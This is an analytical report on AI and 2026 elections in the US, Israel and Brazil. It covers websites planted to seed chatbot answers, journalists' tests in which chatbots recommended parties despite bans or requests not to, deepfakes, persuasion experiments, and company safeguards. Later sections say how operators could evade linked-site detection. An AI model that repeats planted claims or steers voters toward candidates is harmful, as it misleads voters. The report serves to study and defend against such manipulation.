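Walla's *Concern in the Elections Committee* (2026) reports that a senior committee official also warned about political bias in chatbots and the use of personal information to influence voters. The official called on technology companies not to give voting recommendations. Brazil's court had banned such recommendations seven months earlier, but tests there found that chatbots kept making them, which suggests that the difference between a request and a ban mattered less than it might seem.

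The clearest Israeli warning about seeding came in July in a study from the Knesset's research centre, which advises members of parliament. Kahan reports that the researchers, Roy Goldschmidt and Yael Levy Ariel, warned of data poisoning, in which foreign and domestic actors seed chatbots with manipulative claims. They also noted that an open language model is now enough to run thousands of fake accounts in fluent Hebrew. The study is evidence that Israeli officials knew of seeding three months before the vote, but not that anyone used it in Israel.

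Israel was trying to counter these threats with a 1959 election propaganda law. Kennedy reports that the Central Elections Committee had added a requirement to label AI-made posts but acknowledged that a fake can leave a lasting impression even when labeled. Labeling posts also does not address chatbots' answers.

### Testing chatbots on Israeli politics

Two tests by journalists come closest to an audit of chatbots' answers in Hebrew. Both examined which parties the chatbots would recommend.

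For Kahan's test, published two days before the election, ynet gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same political questionnaire. The imaginary voter wanted firm security policies, a regional settlement, a free economy, the separation of religion and state, a constitution and a broad government. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini picked the same three of the 38 party lists: Gadi Eisenkot's Yashar!, the joint list of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, and Avigdor Liberman's Yisrael Beiteinu.

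The chatbots disagreed about the order. ChatGPT and Claude put Eisenkot first, while Gemini gave Bennett and Lapid a match of 92 percent. Grok preferred Yair Golan's Democrats and dropped Liberman. Kahan concludes that chatbots are not fully objective advisers, since each weighs the words in the prompt differently. That is fair, but three of the four produced the same shortlist from 38 options, which is a reasonable performance. The 92 percent figure is misleading because such a precise number implies a method of measurement that Gemini probably didn't have.

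Yeh (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports that appears to describe the same experiment, adds a second voter with firmly right-wing views. ChatGPT and Grok suggested Likud and its allies further to the right. Gemini placed Bennett and Lapid third, and Claude at one point recommended Blue and White, which had withdrawn from the race. ChatGPT had made the same kind of mistake in Brazil when it recommended Tarcísio, and such outdated information can mislead voters even if nobody intends it to.

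In a ynet opinion article, *Even the Chatbot Is Flattering Me for a Vote* (2026), Keren Shahar compared chatbots' answers to new and used accounts. She asked the same four chatbots questions such as which party was best, using several personas and languages. They nearly always refused to choose when the account had no history. When she had friends and colleagues ask the same questions from their own accounts, the chatbots were much more likely to name a party. When Shahar asked ChatGPT herself, it at first said it could not give a personal recommendation, but it named Golan's Democrats after she told it to answer from what it knew about her.

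Her sample was small and consisted largely of people she knew, so we can't estimate a rate from it. Researchers often use clean accounts so that their results are comparable. If Shahar's experience is typical, those accounts will understate how often a chatbot recommends a party to someone who has used it for months. Tests with clean accounts would also miss any tendency to match the recommendation to the user, which Ekō detected only because it had built profiles.

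Shahar also found that two of the four chatbots had invented political diagnostic tools and indices. The links they supplied were broken or led to unrelated articles, whereas the links in VisionHeight's network worked and led to pages that did make the claim. An auditor who only counted links to suspicious websites would have missed these fabrications.

### FakeReporter's findings

The best-documented Israeli deception took place on social media. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, identified more than 100 fake Instagram profiles, some with AI-generated photographs. Blizovsky (2026), in the science site Hayadan, reports that the accounts posed as ordinary Israelis. They attacked the far-right politician Bezalel Smotrich, the former general Ofer Winter and the television station Channel 14, and supported Itamar Ben Gvir, whose party competes with Smotrich's for many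 of the same voters.

FakeReporter also found connections between the profiles and accounts linked to people in the campaign of Ben Gvir's party, Otzma Yehudit. Blizovsky cautions that patterns of following, timing and similar messages can support a suspicion of coordination but don't prove who ordered or paid for the network.

The group also documented a deepfake in which the commentator Ehud Yaari appeared to praise Netanyahu. Copies had more than 250,000 views, and many commenters treated the video as genuine. Blizovsky notes that even this doesn't establish that it changed anyone's vote.

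On election day, false posts drew more than 3 million views in total, most of them for a single post by Netanyahu. He shared a Channel 14 report about unusual crowds at polling stations in Arab communities, with a picture that supposedly showed voters in the town of Sakhnin. Kahan reports that FakeReporter found the picture to be AI-generated and that the post had over 2 million views. The story clearly implied that right-wing voters should hurry to the polls because Arab citizens were voting in large numbers.

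Netanyahu also shared a claim that someone was spoiling ballots for right-wing parties. The elections committee replied that it had found no evidence of systematic spoiling. Without needing AI, an anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers invented a story in which leaders of the Arab party Ra'am brought a truck carrying 8 million shekels in cash to hand out to voters. FakeReporter also reported online infrastructure with suspected links to Iran.

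Politicians' routine use of AI was on a larger scale. Kennedy reports that researchers at Israel's Open University analysed more than 50,000 posts by politicians and parties and found AI-generated deepfakes in almost 15 percent, or roughly 7,500. Likud used AI in just under a third of its posts, the highest share of any party. However, the researchers seem to have defined deepfakes broadly. Kennedy's examples include a baby with the face of Ra'am's leader, Mansour Abbas, which nobody would mistake for a photograph. Only some of the 7,500 posts would have deceived people about what had happened.

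### How far Semafor's grouping holds

| | Brazil | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sites for chatbots | No confirmed case | No confirmed case aimed at Israeli voters | 37 linked sites, possibly more |
| Chatbots tested | Yes, by AFP, Ekō, FGV and others | Yes, in two small tests by journalists | Yes, by NPR, The Washington Post and others |
| Rules in force | Chatbots may not recommend or rank candidates | AI-made posts need a label; officials asked AI companies not to recommend parties | Political committees must identify their websites; 29 states regulate political deepfakes |
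| Main deception observed | Fake images and allegedly fake accounts | Fake images and accounts on social media | Websites posing as local newspapers |

Semafor opened by claiming that partisan actors were manipulating AI platforms in all three countries. The evidence supports a different part of that claim in each country. In the United States, there is good evidence that someone built sites to influence chatbots and that ChatGPT cited them, but not of who ran them. In Israel, some of the partisan actors are known, since Netanyahu posted from his own account, but the falsehoods appeared on social networks rather than chatbots. In Brazil, chatbots were unreliable and at least one treated the candidates very unequally, but there is no proof that any partisan caused this.

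Semafor's later sentence about deepfakes in Brazil and Israel fits the evidence better. Grouping the three countries makes sense if the point was that people used AI to mislead voters in all of them. Chatbots also gave political recommendations in all three, since McQue reported that they did so in the United States. But the evidence of planted websites is limited to the United States, because even the sites that Clock Tower X built for Israel address Americans.

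Planted sites may have been less useful in these two elections. Brazil's runoff was between two of the most heavily covered politicians in the country, and Israelis vote for national party lists, so the main contests had fewer data voids than American House and council races.

The argument has limits, though, because both countries had gaps in online coverage that a planted site could fill. Brazilians also elected governors and members of Congress in October, and many of those candidates must have had very little written about them. Israel's 38 lists included parties that hardly anyone had heard of. Hebrew is a much smaller language online than English, and Pravda's articles turned up especially often in chatbots' answers in smaller languages.

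Finding such sites would take a different kind of test from most of those above. Researchers would have to ask chatbots about obscure candidates in Portuguese or Hebrew, save every link, and look up who registered the websites and when. ITS Rio's project does part of this. It follows seven chatbots, covers the presidential race and governors' races in five states, and assesses source quality as well as rankings and false information.

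## Can a manipulated answer change votes?

A manipulated answer can change votes, but probably very few. For that to happen, a voter has to ask a chatbot about something the planted pages cover, get an answer that uses one of them, believe it, and change their vote because of it. Tests like NPR's measured how often answers cite the pages. Surveys show reasonably well how many people ask, and experiments show roughly how far an answer might persuade them, but nobody has followed real voters through all of these steps.

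### How many voters ask

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of the 5,273 adults Pew Research Center surveyed between 12 and 18 October said they were using AI chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a figure of 21 percent, from a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The AP-NORC figure counts everyone who had used or planned to use AI for information about candidates or ballot questions.

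Some of those people presumably never did so, and others may have counted Google's search summaries as AI. So Pew's 8 percent is the better estimate of chatbot use, and 21 percent is closer to an upper limit. Only 10 percent of respondents in the AP-NORC poll had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for.

Most people in Pew's 8 percent asked chatbots the kind of question that planted pages answer. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, 76 percent of them had looked for candidates' positions and 65 percent for information about candidates' lives and careers. 71 percent had used a chatbot to check something they had heard elsewhere, which is how a false rumour like the one about Talarico can reach a chatbot. These percentages come from 427 people, so each could be off by almost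 six points.

The voters who are easiest to persuade may be the least likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai, reported a poll in which 9 percent of people undecided about their vote for Congress said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican voters.

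Elections also make up a tiny share of what people discuss with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51 percent of them (roughly 1,275) concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent (25) included a request for a voting recommendation. This is consistent with Pew's figure of 8 percent, which counts people and so includes someone who has a hundred conversations about work and one about a Senate race.

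Far more people see AI answers in search results than get news from chatbots. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reported that 77 percent of adults in an August Pew survey saw AI summaries at least sometimes, and that the share who saw them often had risen from 45 to 59 percent in a year. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that 65 percent never get news from chatbots. But the 77 percent covers searches of every kind, including recipes and football scores. Google's summaries also cited none of the VisionHeight network's pages in NPR's tests, so this larger audience was probably out of the operator's reach by late October.

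### Do they believe the answer?

Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on links to other websites less often than users who didn't. A voter who never opens the Kalamazoo Beacon won't notice that all its stories are about one man. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20 percent of adults said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

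Many Americans are wary of chatbots. Haner reported that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll of 1,000 adults in March 2026, 63 percent were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. This wariness may not protect them much, because a person can distrust chatbots and still accept an ordinary-looking sentence about a candidate's plan for housing costs, especially if it links to what appears to be the local paper.

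In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. People's attitudes moved towards the side the summary took by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

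The summaries had less effect on people's intentions. Those stressing harms shifted intentions, but those stressing benefits had no statistically significant effect on intentions or on support for related policies. VisionHeight's network mostly praised its candidates, so the result for benefits may be more relevant. However, the researchers could not establish that the two kinds of summary differed in persuasiveness, and views about health may not change in the same way as views about candidates.

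### When a chatbot sets out to persuade

The best-known experiments appeared in Nature and Science on the same day in December 2025. In the Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. They recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, then 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

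In the American experiment, the chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional video adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved people by up to 10 points.

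A shift on a preference scale may not change a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will still vote for Trump, and a 3.9-point average shift could consist mostly of changes like that. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which would leave about 1.3 points. This fading matters less when someone consults a chatbot the night before voting.

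David Rand of Cornell University, who co-wrote both papers, told 404 Media that the chatbots seemed to change minds mainly by making factual claims and arguments. He thinks the Americans were persuaded less because Harris and Trump were so well known, and people who have already heard a lot of arguments respond less to new ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes experiments in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods also lowered accuracy. Rand doesn't think the false claims were what persuaded people. He says a model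 under pressure to supply more and more facts starts with true ones and begins making things up when it runs out.

In the Nature experiments, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those promoting left-leaning ones in all three countries studied. Rand attributes this to the mix of online material the models learned from. If he is right, a chatbot can mislead voters about one side more than the other even if nobody has planted pages to influence it.

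### Why a planted answer is different

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and they answered each person's objections and made new arguments over several rounds. A planted page can't adapt this way because its text is the same for every reader. A chatbot without such instructions will usually put a sentence or two from the page into an answer that also covers the other candidates. ChatGPT, for example, credited Sean McCann with the most detailed affordability plan without trying to dissuade anyone from voting for his opponent.

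The planted answer does have the advantage that voters may not know it is partisan. Participants in the Nature experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a voter who asks ChatGPT about McCann expects a neutral answer. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot is less persuasive to people who think it is politically biased.

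On balance, the planted answer is probably much weaker. Even readers who trust a claim will change sides only if it gives them a reason to, and "has a detailed plan" is not much of a reason for a committed opponent.

In a more realistic test, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever an opening came up in conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

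Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects amounted to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people. It raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in its group never heard about the subject from it. When it did mention basic income, it was usually brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

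Planted pages avoid the first of these problems because the voter brings up the candidate. The second probably remains, since a planted claim usually takes up only a small part of the answer. Velez and colleagues mention that biased sources could have a larger effect than the one they found. They also expect smaller effects in prominent elections and on more polarised issues, and they chose basic income partly because opinions about it should be easy to move.

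Their results allow a rough estimate of the message's effect on the people who hear it. Assigning people to the quiet chatbot raised the share who heard its argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole 1-point shift came from those people, they shifted by about 2 points on average. The effect was larger among people who had recently given the chatbot an opening in conversation, though the researchers did not assign those openings at random.

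### An estimate for 10,000 voters

These figures are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that 10,000 people vote in a district where someone has built planted sites for one of two candidates. The number of votes that switch to that candidate is

$$V = 10{,}000 \times a \times q \times u \times s \times p$$

Here *a* is the share of voters who ask a chatbot about the election, *q* is the share of those voters who ask about something the planted pages cover, and *u* is the share of that group whose answer repeats the planted message. Among the voters who read such an answer, *s* is the share who don't already support the promoted candidate, and *p* is the share of those non-supporters who then switch to that candidate.

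| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: ask a chatbot about the election | 8% | 8% | 21% |
| *q*: ask about something the pages cover | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| *u*: get an answer with the planted message | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| *s*: don't already support the candidate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *p*: switch after reading it | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| **Votes switched** | **0.05** | **1** | **39** |

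The values for *a* come from the Pew and AP-NORC surveys. The values for *q* are guesses, and the high one is close to the 76 percent of Pew's chatbot users who looked for candidates' positions. The high value for *u* is about the rate at which ChatGPT cited the network in NPR's test. The middle value is half that because some voters use Gemini, which never cited the network, and because a chatbot can cite a site without repeating its message. The middle value for *p* is the 2 points derived from Velez and colleagues' experiment, and the high one comes from counting every point of the largest shifts in Canada and Poland as a vote.

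In the middle case, 800 people ask about the election, 400 ask about a covered subject and 100 get the planted message. Fifty of those 100 don't already support the candidate, and one switches, which moves the margin by two votes. In the high case, the margin moves by about 79 votes, or 0.8 of a percentage point. In the low case, someone would need to plant sites in about 20 such districts to switch one vote.

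The estimate depends most on *p*. Raising only *p* to its high value increases the middle case from one vote to five, while raising only *a*, *u* or *q* increases it to 2.6, 2 or 1.5 votes respectively. *p* also has the widest range, with a high value 20 times its low one, and no one has measured it for a planted answer about a candidate. More citation tests would therefore narrow the estimate only a little.

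A search engine's AI summaries could switch more votes than any chatbot. If 40 percent of the voters read a summary about the race, and the summaries used planted pages as often as in the middle case, five votes would switch. If the summaries never used planted pages, as in NPR's test of Google, they would switch no votes.

In a larger district, such as a House district with 300,000 voters, the same percentages would mean about 30 people switching in the middle case and almost 1,200 in the high case. The middle case would matter only in a near tie, but the high case would move the margin by more than 2,300 votes, enough to reverse a very close result.

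### The case for scepticism

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. AI did not disrupt the 2024 elections, though many predicted it would. They argue that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered more than AI.

Their main reason is that persuading large numbers of voters is hard with any tool. Most people come to an election with party loyalties and social identities formed years earlier, and they choose whom to trust. A message also has to reach them amid everything else they could read or watch. Campaigns have spent enormous sums trying to overcome these obstacles, including $1.35 billion on Google and Meta adverts in the 2024 US presidential election, with little effect.

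Field experiments provide strong evidence that campaign messages have little effect on voters. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In nine new experiments by Kalla and Broockman, the average effect was also zero. Another team removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how much they liked the candidates. The exception was an eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, which changed turnout only slightly.

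If billions of dollars of adverts barely change votes, a few dozen websites that cost perhaps $1,000 to fill are unlikely to do much better in the same races. Simon and Altay's essay came out five months before the Nature and Science papers, but those experiments don't refute it. They showed that a chatbot can persuade people who agree to discuss politics with it, while Simon and Altay doubt that many voters will do so. Simon has since restated the argument in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, an opinion article for Transformer. He accepts that AI is persuasive but thinks it is unlikely to change many election results soon, and he worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions.

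### Why local races may be different

Most of this evidence concerns contests in which voters already had plenty of information, or at least a party label to go by. Many council and judicial candidates run without a party label, and voters may know only their names. If Rand's explanation for the small shifts in the United States is right, shifts should be larger in such races. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries stressing benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue.

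A shortage of information also makes a planted page more likely to appear in the answer. The formula above works badly if each factor is an average over all races, because *u* and *p* will tend to be high in the same races. But far fewer people will ask about a council seat than about the Senate, so *q* will be low for council races.

A hypothetical council election with 10,000 voters shows how these effects might balance under generous assumptions. It assumes that 8 percent of voters ask a chatbot about the election, but only a tenth of those, or 80 people, ask about the council race. The planted message appears in the answers to 80 percent of them, or 64 people. That share is set high because ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report every time NPR asked about the council candidates the Report covered. If 80 percent of those 64 people have no firm preference for the promoted candidate, and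 15 percent of that group change their vote, about eight votes change.

The 15 percent is a shaky estimate. It assumes that the ratio in Velez and colleagues' open conversation, where 0.36 standard deviations corresponded to 21 percentage points, also applies to the quarter of a standard deviation that Xu and colleagues measured. Even so, eight votes are more than the one in the middle case above, although far fewer people ask about the race. A handful of votes occasionally decides a council election, so planted sites have their best chance of deciding a result there.

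### What the midterm results can tell us

No published study appears to have measured whether planted pages changed votes in the midterms. Velez and colleagues published their paper three weeks after the election, but they finished collecting data on 1 October and asked about basic income rather than candidates.

The election results can't show whether manipulated answers changed votes. The middle case above implies a change in the margin of 0.02 percentage points, and the high case implies 0.8. Candidates routinely finish several points above or below what polls and past results would suggest, so neither effect would be noticeable in the results of the ten House candidates with their own fake newspapers.

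Researchers could instead recruit voters before an election, block the planted sites from the chatbot answers that a random half of them receive, and ask everyone afterwards how they voted. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, they would need about 9,800 people in each half who asked a question that would normally bring up a planted page. In the middle case, only one voter in 100 asks such a question, so they would have to recruit nearly a million people for each half. They would need far fewer if they told participants what to ask, but the study would then no longer measure how often voters ask such questions on their own.

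## What can AI companies and election authorities do about it?

AI companies can make planted pages harder for chatbots to find, and election authorities can publish more of the information voters ask about, but neither can stop the manipulation altogether. The most promising measures are probably those that don't require a company to judge political content, such as counting linked sites as one source and telling voters when an answer is based on very little evidence. Before the US midterms, the companies relied mainly on search rankings, official voting data and complaints from outsiders.

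### How Google and OpenAI replied

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the company had found a policy violation and taken "swift action" over the site that ranked above Ballotpedia. Bot Mutiny's account of the reply doesn't name the policy or give a date, so outsiders can't check how quickly Google acted. It is also unclear whether Google acted against one site or all 37. NPR's clean results in late October are consistent with either possibility, since the other sites may never have ranked well.

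OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements", and that the company acts on issues brought to its attention. ChatGPT still linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon in all five answers NPR collected after that reply. OpenAI may have needed more time to fix this, but the election was only days away.

Evans's point about a range of sources is reasonable for a subject with plenty of coverage, but much weaker in a data void, where there is hardly any range and the link a voter is supposed to judge appears to come from a local newspaper.

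Waiting for complaints also favours the operator. VisionHeight published its findings 29 days after the sites went up and 20 days before the vote. Replacement domains would have cost about $10 each, far less than the investigation that exposed the originals, although new sites take time to appear in search results.

### What the companies had promised

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' election policies in June. OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed plans and Google had updated its elections page, but Microsoft had apparently published nothing new for 2026. Microsoft followed in September. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, it acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context."

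| Company | Official voting information | Other election commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Polling places and deadlines in ChatGPT; live vote counts | No political ads; no mass-produced campaign messages |
| Google | The same kinds of data in AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini | AI features use Search's ranking and anti-spam systems |
| Anthropic | A banner linking to a voter information service | Tests for political balance and for misuse |
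| Microsoft | Partnerships for Bing, announced in 2023 | Safeguards announced in September |
| Perplexity | An election hub from 2024, inactive in June | No use for political campaigns |
| xAI | None listed in June | No clear election policy in June |

Most of the detailed commitments concern people who misuse a company's own product. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. A model could pass this test perfectly and still rely on a planted website such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, because in that case the user is an honest voter and the misleading text comes from the search results.

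The same is true of the ban on mass-produced campaign messages in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The operator of VisionHeight's network would have broken the ban if they had written the articles with ChatGPT, but nobody has established which tool they used, if any. OpenAI's only promise about what ChatGPT retrieves was to keep refining how web search "surfaces helpful information with source links".

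Anthropic also tested Claude on more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent. Anthropic counts this as a safeguard because a model's training data goes out of date. It surely is one for a Senate race, but in a council race searching is also how a planted page gets into the answer. Searching less would be a poor remedy, since the model would then have almost no information about the candidates, so the defence has to come from choosing pages carefully.

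### Ranking sources by reputation and age

Search engines rank pages by how well they match the query and by signs that the site is trustworthy, such as links from established sites. Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* says the company's AI features draw on these ranking systems and on SpamBrain, its AI-based spam filter. Gemini's clean record in NPR's test suggests that this helps, but part of that record may be due to Google's action against at least one site, which ordinary ranking alone had placed above Ballotpedia.

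Ranking also has little effect when there are few pages to rank. There were only five pages about Dana Whitlock, the invented council candidate, and three of them were planted. A chatbot that reads the top ten results would read all five, even if the planted pages were ranked last. A minimum standard would remove the planted pages, but the chatbot would then have to tell users that it had found nothing about Whitlock's views on rents.

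A minimum age for websites is the simplest such standard. A 90-day rule would have kept all 37 sites out of chatbots' answers until mid-December, about six weeks after the election. The rule would probably work only once, because the next operator would register its domains in the spring. One Nation's Alaska Navigator, whose domain dates from March, would have passed by the end of June, and most of Metric Media's sites would have passed years ago. An operator could also rent space on an older site, like the one where search engines quickly found Guerra and colleagues' test pages.

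A 90-day rule would block honest newcomers, such as a first-time candidate's new campaign site or a newsroom that opened in August because the town's paper had closed.

### Spotting linked sites

A company can look for sites that share an operator by comparing registration times, certificate records and text. The text comparison is easy to automate. A program breaks each article into overlapping runs of a few words and measures how many runs the articles share. For example, one site might publish the sentence "Dana Whitlock is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing" and another might publish the same sentence with "taxes" in place of "housing". Each version contains ten three-word runs, and nine of them match. The two sentences therefore share nine of eleven distinct runs, or 82 percent. Articles about Whitlock written independently by two reporters would share far fewer, apart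 from quotations.

The chatbot could then treat the whole cluster as one source and pass only one copy of each claim to the language model. That would remove the advantage of repetition that Schuster and colleagues measured. It would weaken the network's claims about McCann but not remove them, because a single planted page would remain.

Real newspapers often share owners and text. A chain may register dozens of domains at once, build them from one template and run the same wire story on all of them. Counting those copies as one source is more accurate than counting each separately and does the chain little harm, but removing them from the results would be a serious mistake.

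When a filter removes copies of the same story, it also matters which one it keeps. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* argues that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies rather than the originals, and can't reliably tell a Reuters report from a content farm's rewrite. A careless filter could therefore credit the content farm and drop the original report.

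Operators can evade detection with little effort. Registering 36 domains in eight minutes was careless, and someone who spread the purchases over two months and had a language model reword every article would leave much weaker evidence. Detection can also be slow. Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025) reports that CopyCop, the pro-Russian network, registered 35 sites in January 2025 that Recorded Future's researchers did not detect until April. With a similar delay, VisionHeight's network, created seven weeks before the midterms, would have been detected only after the vote.

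### Preferring official election sources

For questions about how and where to vote, companies can use data from election offices instead of the open web. Democracy Works, a non-profit, collects the locations of polling places, early voting sites and drop-off points from state and local officials. It has worked with Google since 2018 (Democracy Works, *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). Richardson announced that this information would appear in Google's AI products (*How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026). OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT by 20 October.

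Anthropic began by showing a banner above Claude's answer with a link to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The banner does not correct mistakes in the answer below it. Democracy Works' *Preventing Mis- and Disinformation* describes a later agreement under which Claude would use the organization's data in its answers, at least for where to vote and what to bring.

Nobody has published a comparison of error rates with and without these feeds that isolates their effect. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* found that chatbots now avoid some obvious errors but still give less complete information than state and local sources. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, found that answers were becoming more accurate but were incomplete and inconsistent.

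Official data can protect voters from a planted page with the wrong election date, but VisionHeight's network mostly published praise. Better data on polling places also would not have affected the answer to NPR's question about which candidate has the best affordability plan, since election offices don't take a position on that.

Election offices could fill some of that gap without taking sides. Washington and Oregon already mail households a pamphlet in which candidates describe their own positions. If every state put such statements online as plain text and let AI crawlers copy them, a chatbot asked about an obscure race would have at least one page per candidate with a clearly identified author. Candidates would describe themselves favorably, but the chatbot could attribute those descriptions to them.

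Official sources can be wrong too. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center asked what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted federal agency publishes bad information about elections. He didn't have an answer. For voting procedures, it is probably safest for chatbots to prefer information from the local office that runs the election.

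### Telling voters what an answer rests on

A chatbot could describe a source as well as link to it. For the Kalamazoo Beacon, it would have been enough to say that the site was five weeks old, didn't name its owner, and had published 16 articles, all about Sean McCann. These facts are checkable, and stating them doesn't require an opinion about McCann. The chatbot could also disclose that the sites were connected, as DiResta wanted the operator to do.

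A note describing a source has to go in the answer itself, because few people follow the links. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) counted 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers from seven AI products, or about ten per answer. Few people would read ten descriptions, so the chatbot would need to describe only the sources that a claim about a candidate depends on.

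Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt suggests the simpler step of having chatbots flag answers for which they have found little information, as many search engines do. The chatbots in Guerra and colleagues' test seldom gave such warnings. The drawback is that many local races are data voids, with little information to find, and if almost every answer about a council election carries the same warning, voters will soon stop noticing it.

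It is unclear how much either kind of notice would change voters' reactions. The closest evidence is DiGiuseppe and Robison's study of perceived bias, which is about distrust of the chatbot rather than distrust of one of its sources.

### Refusing to answer

A company can also train a filter to recognise election questions and send a fixed reply. Google restricted such questions in Gemini before the 2024 election and extended the restrictions to AI Overviews. Bernard found that by June 2026 Gemini and AI Mode were answering election questions, while Google's ordinary search still left out AI content in a quick test. NPR may therefore have found no planted sites in AI Overviews partly because Google didn't show an overview for some of the questions. Google was showing overviews for at least some political searches, since one repeated the false claim about Talarico.

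Gemini's seven refusals in NPR's test probably achieved very little, because Gemini also avoided the network whenever it answered. A voter who was refused would have had to look elsewhere, perhaps by asking ChatGPT.

Broad filters also block harmless questions. In early 2025, Windows Central reported that Copilot was struggling to provide even basic information about politics and elections. Chatbots are also good at disputing election conspiracy theories, so refusing to answer would make things worse for a voter who hears that voting machines are rigged. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests kept disputing such theories even when the researchers posed as sympathisers and pressed them repeatedly.

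OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals against a model when they measure political bias. Bernard doubts that declining to discuss a subject is evidence of bias. He is right if the chatbot refuses everyone equally, but Meta AI refused very unevenly in Brazil, which is a reason to keep measuring refusals.

A narrower refusal would withhold less information from users. The chatbot could report what each candidate has proposed but decline to say whose plan is best or most detailed. Brazil's rules ask for roughly this. Such a refusal would have kept the chatbot from producing the sentence that was most useful to the Beacon.

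### Who decides which sources count

Any company that filters political sources makes a political choice. In October 2026, removing VisionHeight's network would have hurt mostly Democrats, while removing One Nation's six sites would have hurt Republicans. A company that acts on whichever network journalists expose will look partisan to somebody, even if it applies the same rule each time.

The companies have reason to be nervous about this. Bernard notes that the right accuses them of building models biased against conservatives. In March, Democratic senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies recommending stronger measures against deceptive election content.

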